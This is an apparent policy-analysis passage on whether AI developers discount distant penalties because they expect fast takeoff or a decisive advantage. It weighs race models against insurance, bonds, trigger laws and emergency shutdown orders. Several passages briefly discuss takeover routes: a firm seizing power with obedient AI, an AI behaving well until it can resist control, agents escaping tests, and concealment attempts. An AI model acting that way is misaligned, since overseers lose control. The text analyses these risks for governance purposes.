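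Developers also bear some of a penalty's burden before it is imposed. By the time California sued over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had shared information with the attorney general's office, published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to a spokesperson quoted by Boone. Listed companies must also tell shareholders about major lawsuits when they begin. Other developers could face similar lawsuits, since the California Attorney General said the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with its laws.

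In the running example, a developer with an h of 30% values the distant sanction at about $10 million. If the events leading to the sanction would also cost the developer $60 million within four months in lawyers' fees, lost customers and delayed products, the precaution becomes worth buying again. These early costs then affect the decision about as much as the $200 million fine does, although they are less than a third of its size.

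Safety work that a developer began under an earlier threat of penalties may also continue for a while. If its leaders decide in 2028 that penalties no longer matter, the company will still have its monitoring software, its testing team and employees who would object to cuts. But lasting precautions, such as the software, are more likely to survive than recurring ones, such as the time allowed for testing each model.

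### Do short timelines change developers' conduct?

A company would have little reason to admit that it ignored a future law because it expected AI to make the law irrelevant. Evidence would have to come from internal documents or from the company's conduct, which is hard to interpret.

Some of what developers do suggests that they take distant penalties seriously. In April 2026, OpenAI backed a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic harm. It had little reason to do so unless it thought courts might still award damages after a catastrophe, although it may have been thinking of a catastrophe that the world would easily survive. Donors on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on elections to a House of Representatives that will sit until January 2029, which suggests they think legislation will still matter for at least part of that time.

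This evidence is weak because the spending is small for the companies and donors involved. A donor who saw only a 30% chance that laws would still matter in 2029 could think it worth spending $25 million to influence them, and supporting a liability bill costs even less.

Short timelines can also make a developer more careful. Someone who thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive next year has more reason to worry about accidents or theft. Christiano argues that developers should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Anthropic expects rapid progress and has delayed the training of its next model. Comparing the conduct of companies with short and long timelines would therefore not show whether they discount penalties, because a company could ignore the penalties completely and still take every precaution out of fear of the technology.

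An experiment could separate the effect of short timelines from the effect of fearing the technology. Researchers could describe the same testing law to managers at AI developers, telling some that penalties would arrive within a year and others that they would take five, and ask all of them when they expected a takeoff. Ordinary discounting should make everyone care somewhat less about the later penalty. If the extra delay made a much bigger difference to managers who expected a takeoff within three years, that would be good evidence that short timelines weaken the threat of regulation. Fear of the technology would not explain this result, because the length of the delay would have nothing to do with how dangerous the managers thought AI was.

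## Expecting a decisive advantage as a reason to discount future rules

A developer may expect courts and regulators to keep working but still expect to escape punishment. It may think that its AI will make it too powerful to punish, or so useful to the government that officials will not want to punish it. Unlike a general takeoff, this outcome depends on which developer gains the advantage first, so a company that hopes to be first has a reason to skip any precaution that might let a rival overtake it.

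A decisive advantage is a technological lead so large that rivals and governments can no longer constrain whoever holds it. The argument for discounting future rules because of one has four steps:

1. A lead in AI can become decisive.
2. This company might be the one to gain it.
3. A company with such a lead could escape the law or rewrite it.
4. Penalties due after that point therefore count for little today.

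People who believe the first step usually expect an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might, for example, turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be enough, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far better than any human.

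Most of this literature is about states, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some writers think a non-state actor could also take over the world this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider it possible for a single company to end up with almost all global power. They also explain how its leaders might escape the law. A dictator today needs many supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those people can refuse. If obedient AI did their jobs, their refusal would no longer matter.

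Even without superintelligence, a developer could become too useful to punish. Suppose the developer in the running example supplies software that the army depends on, and this lowers the chance of enforcement from 40% to 20%. The expected sanction falls from about $30 million to $15 million, so the $20 million precaution is no longer worth its cost. However, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs would not share the army's reason for leniency.

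### Comparing the prize with the sanction

Suppose the outside tests in the running example also delay the developer, lowering its chance of winning the race from 20% to 19.9%. If winning is worth $100 billion, the delay has an expected cost of $100 million, over three times the expected sanction. The tests now cost the developer $120 million in total, so it skips them even if it is certain that a court could still fine it. To change the decision, the fine would have to be about $800 million instead of $200 million.

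If the tests caused no delay, they would be worth about $10 million more to the developer than they cost. Even a much smaller fall in its chance of winning, of 0.01 percentage points, would cancel that margin.

The prospect of escaping the fine matters less. If winning would put the developer beyond the courts' reach before the fine was due, a 20% chance of winning would reduce the expected sanction only from $30 million to $24 million. Ignoring the delay, the developer would still buy the tests unless it thought its chance of winning was above one in three. So the prospect of escaping the fine should affect only very confident companies, while the prize can affect any company that thinks a precaution might make it lose the race.

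Many precautions do not slow a developer down, though. Recording dangerous requests, for example, need not delay the next model. The comparison also leaves out what the developer itself could lose in an accident, including the decisive advantage it is seeking.

### A race between teams that skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI in which the risk of losing everything does not prevent recklessness. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

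A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Here s is the safety level, n is the number of teams, and µ is the highest possible skill. A high µ means that a team gains little by taking risks, because skill mostly decides the race. With µ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

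| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that knows it has a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

The model has no regulator, but suppose a government can fine the winner in proportion to the safety it skipped. The maximum fine, for skipping all of it, is F, expressed as a fraction of the prize. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information would then each choose a safety level of (1 + 3F) ÷ (2 + 2F). If the prize is $100 billion, a maximum fine of $200 million lowers the chance of disaster only from 50% to 49.8%, while a maximum of $20 billion lowers it to 33%. Neither fine has any effect if both teams expect that the government will be unable to fine the winner.

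*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### When the threat comes from a rival

Competition may still worry a developer that does not fear the courts. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unless a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

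The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose full-speed development raises a company's profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 12%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Two companies that start level, with safety keeping up, then face three possibilities:

- If racing carries a yearly risk of disaster below 4%, they cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
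- Between 4% and 10%, they may settle into either racing or a safe pace.
- Above 10%, a safe pace can last, but permanent racing by both cannot, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research, α is the gain from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's progress.

In the middle range, the threat of a future race can restrain both companies now. Each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and both race forever if either speeds up. This works if both companies prefer a lasting safe pace to a lasting race. The competitor imposes the penalty, so it needs no law and does not depend on the courts surviving.

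Secrecy weakens this threat. A company that can hide its progress for six months can gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed progress on its rival before the rival reacts. At intermediate risk, companies keep to the safe pace only if the delay before rivals react is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

The finding that openness helps differs from the result of the earlier race model, in which information increases the danger, because companies in this model can respond to each other. They can therefore use information to punish cheating. Teams in the earlier model choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win.

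*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that each suspect the other might be the kind that never stops racing. If trust is low enough, both keep racing until a disaster occurs.

A company that expects a decisive advantage has less reason to fear a rival's retaliation. In both of these models, a lead increases profits but never ends the competition. If a secret six-month sprint could put a company permanently ahead, a rival's threat to race afterwards would not deter it.

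### The prize and the White House Accord

Gan adds a prize to the takeoff model described earlier. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing sooner improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, but if any developer causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

The prize is commercial leadership, which is less than a decisive advantage, and arriving first does not guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. Even so, Gan's figures imply that if three developers are level, a delay of about two days would lower the delayed developer's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, which was enough to outweigh the sanction in the running example.

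| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule limits research at all three | 69 months | 6% |

Racing developers are reluctant to slow down because each keeps the full benefit of better odds of winning but counts only part of the danger that its speed adds. If only one developer slows to the pace the common rule would set, the others slow somewhat too, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

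The White House Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every developer raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would also race faster once racing was safer, which would offset part of the benefit. Adding a common rule on research to the same safety work would lower the chance to about 4%.

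These results do not show that a prize drives real developers, because Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to explain that. The importance of the prize also depends on the assumed danger. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but only 69% if the chance is 25%. The model does not measure how well audits would work.

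### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a technology company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more right away. Games lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, more than four times what anyone could earn from nine rounds of development.

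A winner who had played unsafely could lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. It resembled a penalty that confiscates a winner's gains, although the players faced no regulator. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

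The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played safely, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with about 80% higher odds that the participant would play unsafely next.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe move. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The pattern also changed after a player had just played unsafely. The researchers chose these tests after their original predictions failed, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

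If the result holds for companies, the threat of regulation may have the least effect on those that are losing. Under the decisive-advantage argument, a leader would instead discount penalties, because it has the best chance of escaping them.

### Would a lead last long enough?

Leads in AI have recently been short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the research group's index of AI capabilities for about a year from March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. (A company can lead for longer if its own next model takes over.)

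Followers are also close behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

Supporters of the argument can reply that a short lead would matter more during an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation of AI research could make progress ten times faster within about 18 months, if nothing else held it back. A seven-week lead would then equal more than a year of progress at today's pace.

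But the leader would also have to do something decisive in those seven weeks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing overestimate the chance of a decisive advantage. It describes one view that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons, such as drones, which take time to build. A state might also need to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Chan and colleagues add that experiments and new supply chains could slow even superhuman AI.

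Any one developer's chance is smaller still. If there is a 10% chance that anyone gains a decisive advantage, and five developers are equally likely to gain it, each has a 2% chance. That would reduce the expected sanction in the running example by only about $600,000. The prize could still influence a company with a 2% chance if taking a precaution would lower that chance to 1.9%. Company leaders may also rate their own chances much higher.

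### What the winner would still need

A government may take control of a company before its lead becomes decisive. The US government took over the country's railways in 1917 and ran them until 1920. Its power to do this is limited, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a proposal for a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme could make the leading developer a government contractor.

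Governments can also control who uses a company's products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out cyber operations. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, so being useful to one part of the government did not protect Anthropic from restrictions by another.

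These powers help only if officials learn of a company's lead before it becomes decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, and that existing reporting rules do not adequately cover such automation.

A leading company would also depend on other people for chips, electricity and revenue. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could reduce this dependence by buying land for power generation, or by making exclusive deals for minerals and semiconductor materials, before others realised their value. But land titles and exclusive contracts are worth little without courts to enforce them, so the company would need the legal system until it could defend its property itself.

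A company seeking a decisive advantage might also need military protection. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states in an AGI race would consider sabotage and physical attacks to avoid domination by a rival. A private company has no army to defend its data centres, so it would probably have to rely on the government whose laws it hoped to escape.

Finally, a company would need the cooperation of its staff and the public, at least until AI could replace the people who might refuse to obey. It would start with little public goodwill. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. OpenAI's staff have already helped stop one political donation by its president, and they would have much stronger reasons to resist a seizure of power.

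These obstacles make it unlikely that a developer could ignore every government, but they matter less to one that only wants favourable treatment. Such a company could get it without defeating the state or becoming independent of suppliers, if officials decided that punishing the company would hurt them too much.

### What developers have said about dominance

Some AI company leaders have warned about the power of companies like their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed AI companies as a source of risk, after authoritarian governments, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He pointed to the companies' data centres, expertise and influence over millions of users, and wrote that "the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny". Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was also uneasy that power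 had become concentrated in the industry so suddenly and almost by accident.

When Anthropic writes about winning, it usually means countries winning. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in developing AI and should protect their lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient. A developer could hold this view and still accept strict regulation at home, but it could also use it to argue against any rule that might slow it down relative to China.

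OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A company that kept the second promise would give up its chance at a decisive advantage in the situation where the race models predict the most reckless behaviour.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the models in which companies prefer mutual restraint but do not trust their rivals to keep to it.

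None of these statements shows that a developer expects to be above the law. Amodei has compared political institutions with Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He was complaining that governments act too slowly, not predicting that a company would become more powerful than they are.

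## Sanctions that take effect early

A developer that expects AI to advance faster than the courts can act should still respond to a penalty that arrives soon. In the running example, suppose that penalties have a 30% chance each year of losing their force. An expected sanction three years away is then worth about $10 million today, half the cost of the precaution. If the wait falls to one year, the sanction is worth about $25 million, and the precaution is worth taking again. A legislature that kept the three-year wait would have to raise the fine from $200 million to almost $500 million to get the same effect.

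### Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills the people who would have sued. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts charge for this risk earlier, when an AI causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for. The developer would compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

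A simplified example shows how a court might set punitive damages. Suppose a weakness in a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same weakness has a 5% chance of causing a small accident first, punitive damages of $2 billion after that accident would cost the developer $100 million on average, giving it reason to spend up to that much on fixing the weakness.

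Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice would probably lead to no extra damages, but an AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company might lead to large ones. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that without this limit, companies could have a strong incentive to eliminate the smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe while doing little to prevent the catastrophe itself. A developer might, for example, block its agents' access to outside websites without finding out why they try to break into them.

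Weil concedes that the proposal would also not work well if the key decision-makers expect warning accidents to be rare. If the chance of a small accident in the example were 0.1% instead of 5%, the damages would have to be $100 billion to have the same effect, and few developers could pay that. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control might not cause any small accidents before a large one.

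Near-miss damages also don't speed up the lawsuit, so they may come too late to influence a developer that expects a takeoff soon. And the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a $2 billion award would probably need victims with losses of over $200 million.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurance premium is due every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. Weil now combines near-miss damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

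Suppose the developer in the running example must buy $2 billion of insurance cover at a yearly premium of 8%, or $160 million. If the insurer lowers the rate to 6.5% for developers that hire outside testers, the developer saves $30 million in the first year, more than the testers cost. It therefore has reason to hire them even if it thinks courts will be powerless by 2030.

A law meant to make developers budget now for distant losses would need to require "occurrence" insurance policies, which cover accidents that happen while the policy is in force, even if victims sue years later. The premium for a 2027 occurrence policy has to include the expected cost of a 2031 lawsuit over a 2027 accident. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that victims make while it is in force, so a 2027 policy of that type would not cover the 2031 lawsuit.

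Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Studies of pollution suggest that insurance against frequent, minor spills sometimes makes companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic spills makes them more careful. Specialist insurers tend to be best at reducing harm. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

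Trout expects little benefit from a law that makes many AI companies buy about $100 million of insurance for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

Trout instead recommends a law that covers only a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it does not own. The insurer could then lose a lot of money from a single accident, so it would have a reason to study the risk in advance.

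The main obstacle is that insurers may not want to sell such a policy. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars at annual premiums of 6% to 10%, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if they don't. Creating either institution could take years, so developers might not pay their first premium before a fast takeoff.

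Insurers may also struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones. If they set premiums by company size alone, the developer in the example gets no discount for hiring testers. Trout replies that insurers could refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, and that even crude premiums would discourage companies from expanding too fast. An insurer can also reduce its payouts by helping a customer avoid blame, for instance by advising it to keep fewer records. Trout thinks this is less likely under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

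### Bonds and recoverable pay

A company can also put up money before it does anything risky. US coal companies, for example, must post a bond before they open a surface mine, and they get it back once they have restored the land. As in Tan's collateral proposal, a frontier developer could deposit $200 million with a custodian before releasing a model and lose the deposit if it broke a safety rule.

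A bond makes it much easier to collect a penalty from a company that might otherwise be unable to pay, but it does not automatically solve the problem of short horizons. Suppose the custodian will decide in three years whether to return the money. A developer that expects the whole system to have collapsed by then has no reason to think that following the rules will affect whether it gets the money back, so the bond gives it no more incentive to comply than a fine due on the same date. To change that developer's conduct, the custodian would have to decide sooner, for example following an audit six months after the release.

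The burden of proof also matters. If a regulator must prove a violation before the developer loses the bond, an overworked regulator will let many developers off. Requiring the developer to produce an auditor's certificate to get its money back means that it no longer benefits from the regulator's delays.

Recoverable pay applies the same idea to executives. Since 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to take back executive bonuses based on accounts the company later corrected, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A similar rule for safety violations could recover pay from executives who leave before the company pays a fine, but like other late penalties, it would not deter those who expect an AI takeoff before the penalty arrives. Withholding the bonus until an auditor has approved that year's safety work would be more effective.

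The penalties also have to be large enough to deter executives. An executive with $1 billion in company shares gains $100 million if an early release raises the share price by 10%, so the threat of losing a $5 million bonus would have little effect. A strong rule would have to cover shares as well, but it would give executives more reason to hide problems from the auditor.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

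A legislature can pass a law now whose duties start only when AI reaches a defined point. Developers then can't count on legislative delay. If the testing law in the running example were already in place and the developer were sure that its next model would meet the trigger, p would be 100%. With a one-year wait for the penalty, the expected sanction would be about $51 million, even at an h of 30%.

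It is hard to choose a trigger that both tracks danger and can be measured. The FRONTIER Act uses computing power and money. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the 10^26-operation threshold counts later substantial modifications to a model, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting up training. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

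Officials can check these figures against accounts and computing records, but the figures are only loosely related to danger. A more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the thresholds. The bill would let an official raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

Other proposals use triggers tied more closely to the danger but harder to measure. A Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) covers models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health. Somebody has to decide what counts as performing well, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology results suggest that tests may not settle the question. A developer could also test its models half-heartedly to try to avoid the duties.

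The recommendations California is considering include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But developers hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when human input ends. Anthropic's November judgment about its research threshold relied on the company's own forecasts. If a law did the same, each company could influence when its duties began.

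### Orders to restrict or shut down a model

A government can also order a developer to stop using a model until it fixes a problem. Three members of Congress proposed this in November 2026 in an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would combine civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement did not define that danger in measurable terms. A day earlier, California's recommendations had included a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

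The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, sets out such a power in more detail. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order restricting a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

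An order suspending sales can cost a developer much more than a fine. A model that earns $10 billion a year would lose about $1.2 billion in sales during a 45-day suspension. If skipping the outside tests in the running example created a 3% chance of such an order a year from now, the expected loss would be worth about $24 million today at an h of 30%. The developer would therefore pay for the tests.

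Orders also become more threatening as AI progress speeds up. At the rate in Gan's model, a 45-day suspension would lower a developer's chance of winning the race by about two percentage points, an expected loss of $2 billion if the prize is $100 billion. If a developer dismisses a fine because it expects a takeoff, that same expectation gives it strong reason to fear losing six weeks.

However, skipping a test would rarely be enough to justify an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act allows these orders only when there is an imminent risk of a catastrophe on roughly the scale SB 53 uses, which is about 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft that also limited government action to imminent catastrophic risks. If the developer in the example thinks its chance of an order is 0.1% instead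 of 3%, its expected loss falls below $1 million.

Milder orders might be more credible, because officials will hesitate to shut down a product that millions of people use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two other members of Congress introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security start by slowing a system down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Its triggers include a model's attempts at concealment (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*). Officials could act on such an attempt without first predicting how many people might die. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

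The federal government has already shown that it will intervene. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Sokhansanj criticised the restrictions as heavy-handed, arguing that the powers were not designed for frontier AI and that the company had no due process. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. This would protect companies, and it may also make the threat of such orders more credible, since courts would be less likely to overturn an order made under a clear procedure.

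Officials also need to learn about the danger in time. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, which would have access to their records and have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But a new Commerce Department official would first have to license these organisations, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates that post. Until the office has staff, developers may reasonably doubt the threat of early sanctions.

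### Speed, credibility and the danger of a rush

The designs differ in how soon they cost a developer money, and in whether it can escape them by acting first.

| Design | When the developer first pays | Main reason to doubt the threat | Danger of a rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | After an accident and a lawsuit | Small accidents may not happen first | Low, if courts can judge past conduct |
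| Compulsory insurance | Every year once the duty starts | Insurers may refuse to sell cover | Moderate before the start date |
| Bonds | Before release | The custodian may decide too late | High before the start date |
| Recoverable pay | When the company withholds a bonus | Executives may have more to gain from shares | Low |
| Trigger-based duties | When a model meets the trigger | Developers may dispute the measurement | High near the threshold |
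| Emergency orders | Within days of an official finding | Officials may not know or may hesitate | Low, except for open weights |

The risk that developers will rush to release models before a rule takes effect comes mostly from exemptions for earlier models. If a bond or insurance requirement also applied to models already on the market, releasing one a month early would save the developer only a month's costs. Emergency orders also give developers less reason to rush, because officials can restrict an old model as easily as a new one. But a model is harder to restrict once its weights are public, so a developer that fears an order may publish its weights sooner.

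### The case against early penalties

A government that acts before harm occurs will sometimes punish harmless work. Suppose two of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches both but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Officials who relied on the test would suspend about seven models, five of them harmless. Security teams might be using some of those five to find and fix software weaknesses, so suspending them could make people less safe.

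Near-miss damages depend even more on guesswork. In the earlier example, the award is $2 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but $20 million if it is 1 in 10 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. A developer might respond by abandoning useful products that occasionally cause small accidents.

Early payments also favour large, established companies. A $160 million premium is about a third of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but only 0.3% for one that takes in $50 billion. A start-up might have to raise money for a bond that a large rival could pay for with cash it already has. Trout would reduce this problem by requiring cover only from the few developers at the frontier, or by requiring less from smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act likewise reserves its heaviest duties for the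 largest companies. But a small developer can also build a dangerous model, so exemptions that protect competition leave some risk uncovered.

These objections apply less to sanctions that a government can quickly reverse. If officials wrongly suspend a model for 45 days, the developer loses six weeks of sales and perhaps its competitive position, whereas a mistaken jury award of $2 billion may bankrupt a smaller developer before an appeal court can correct it.
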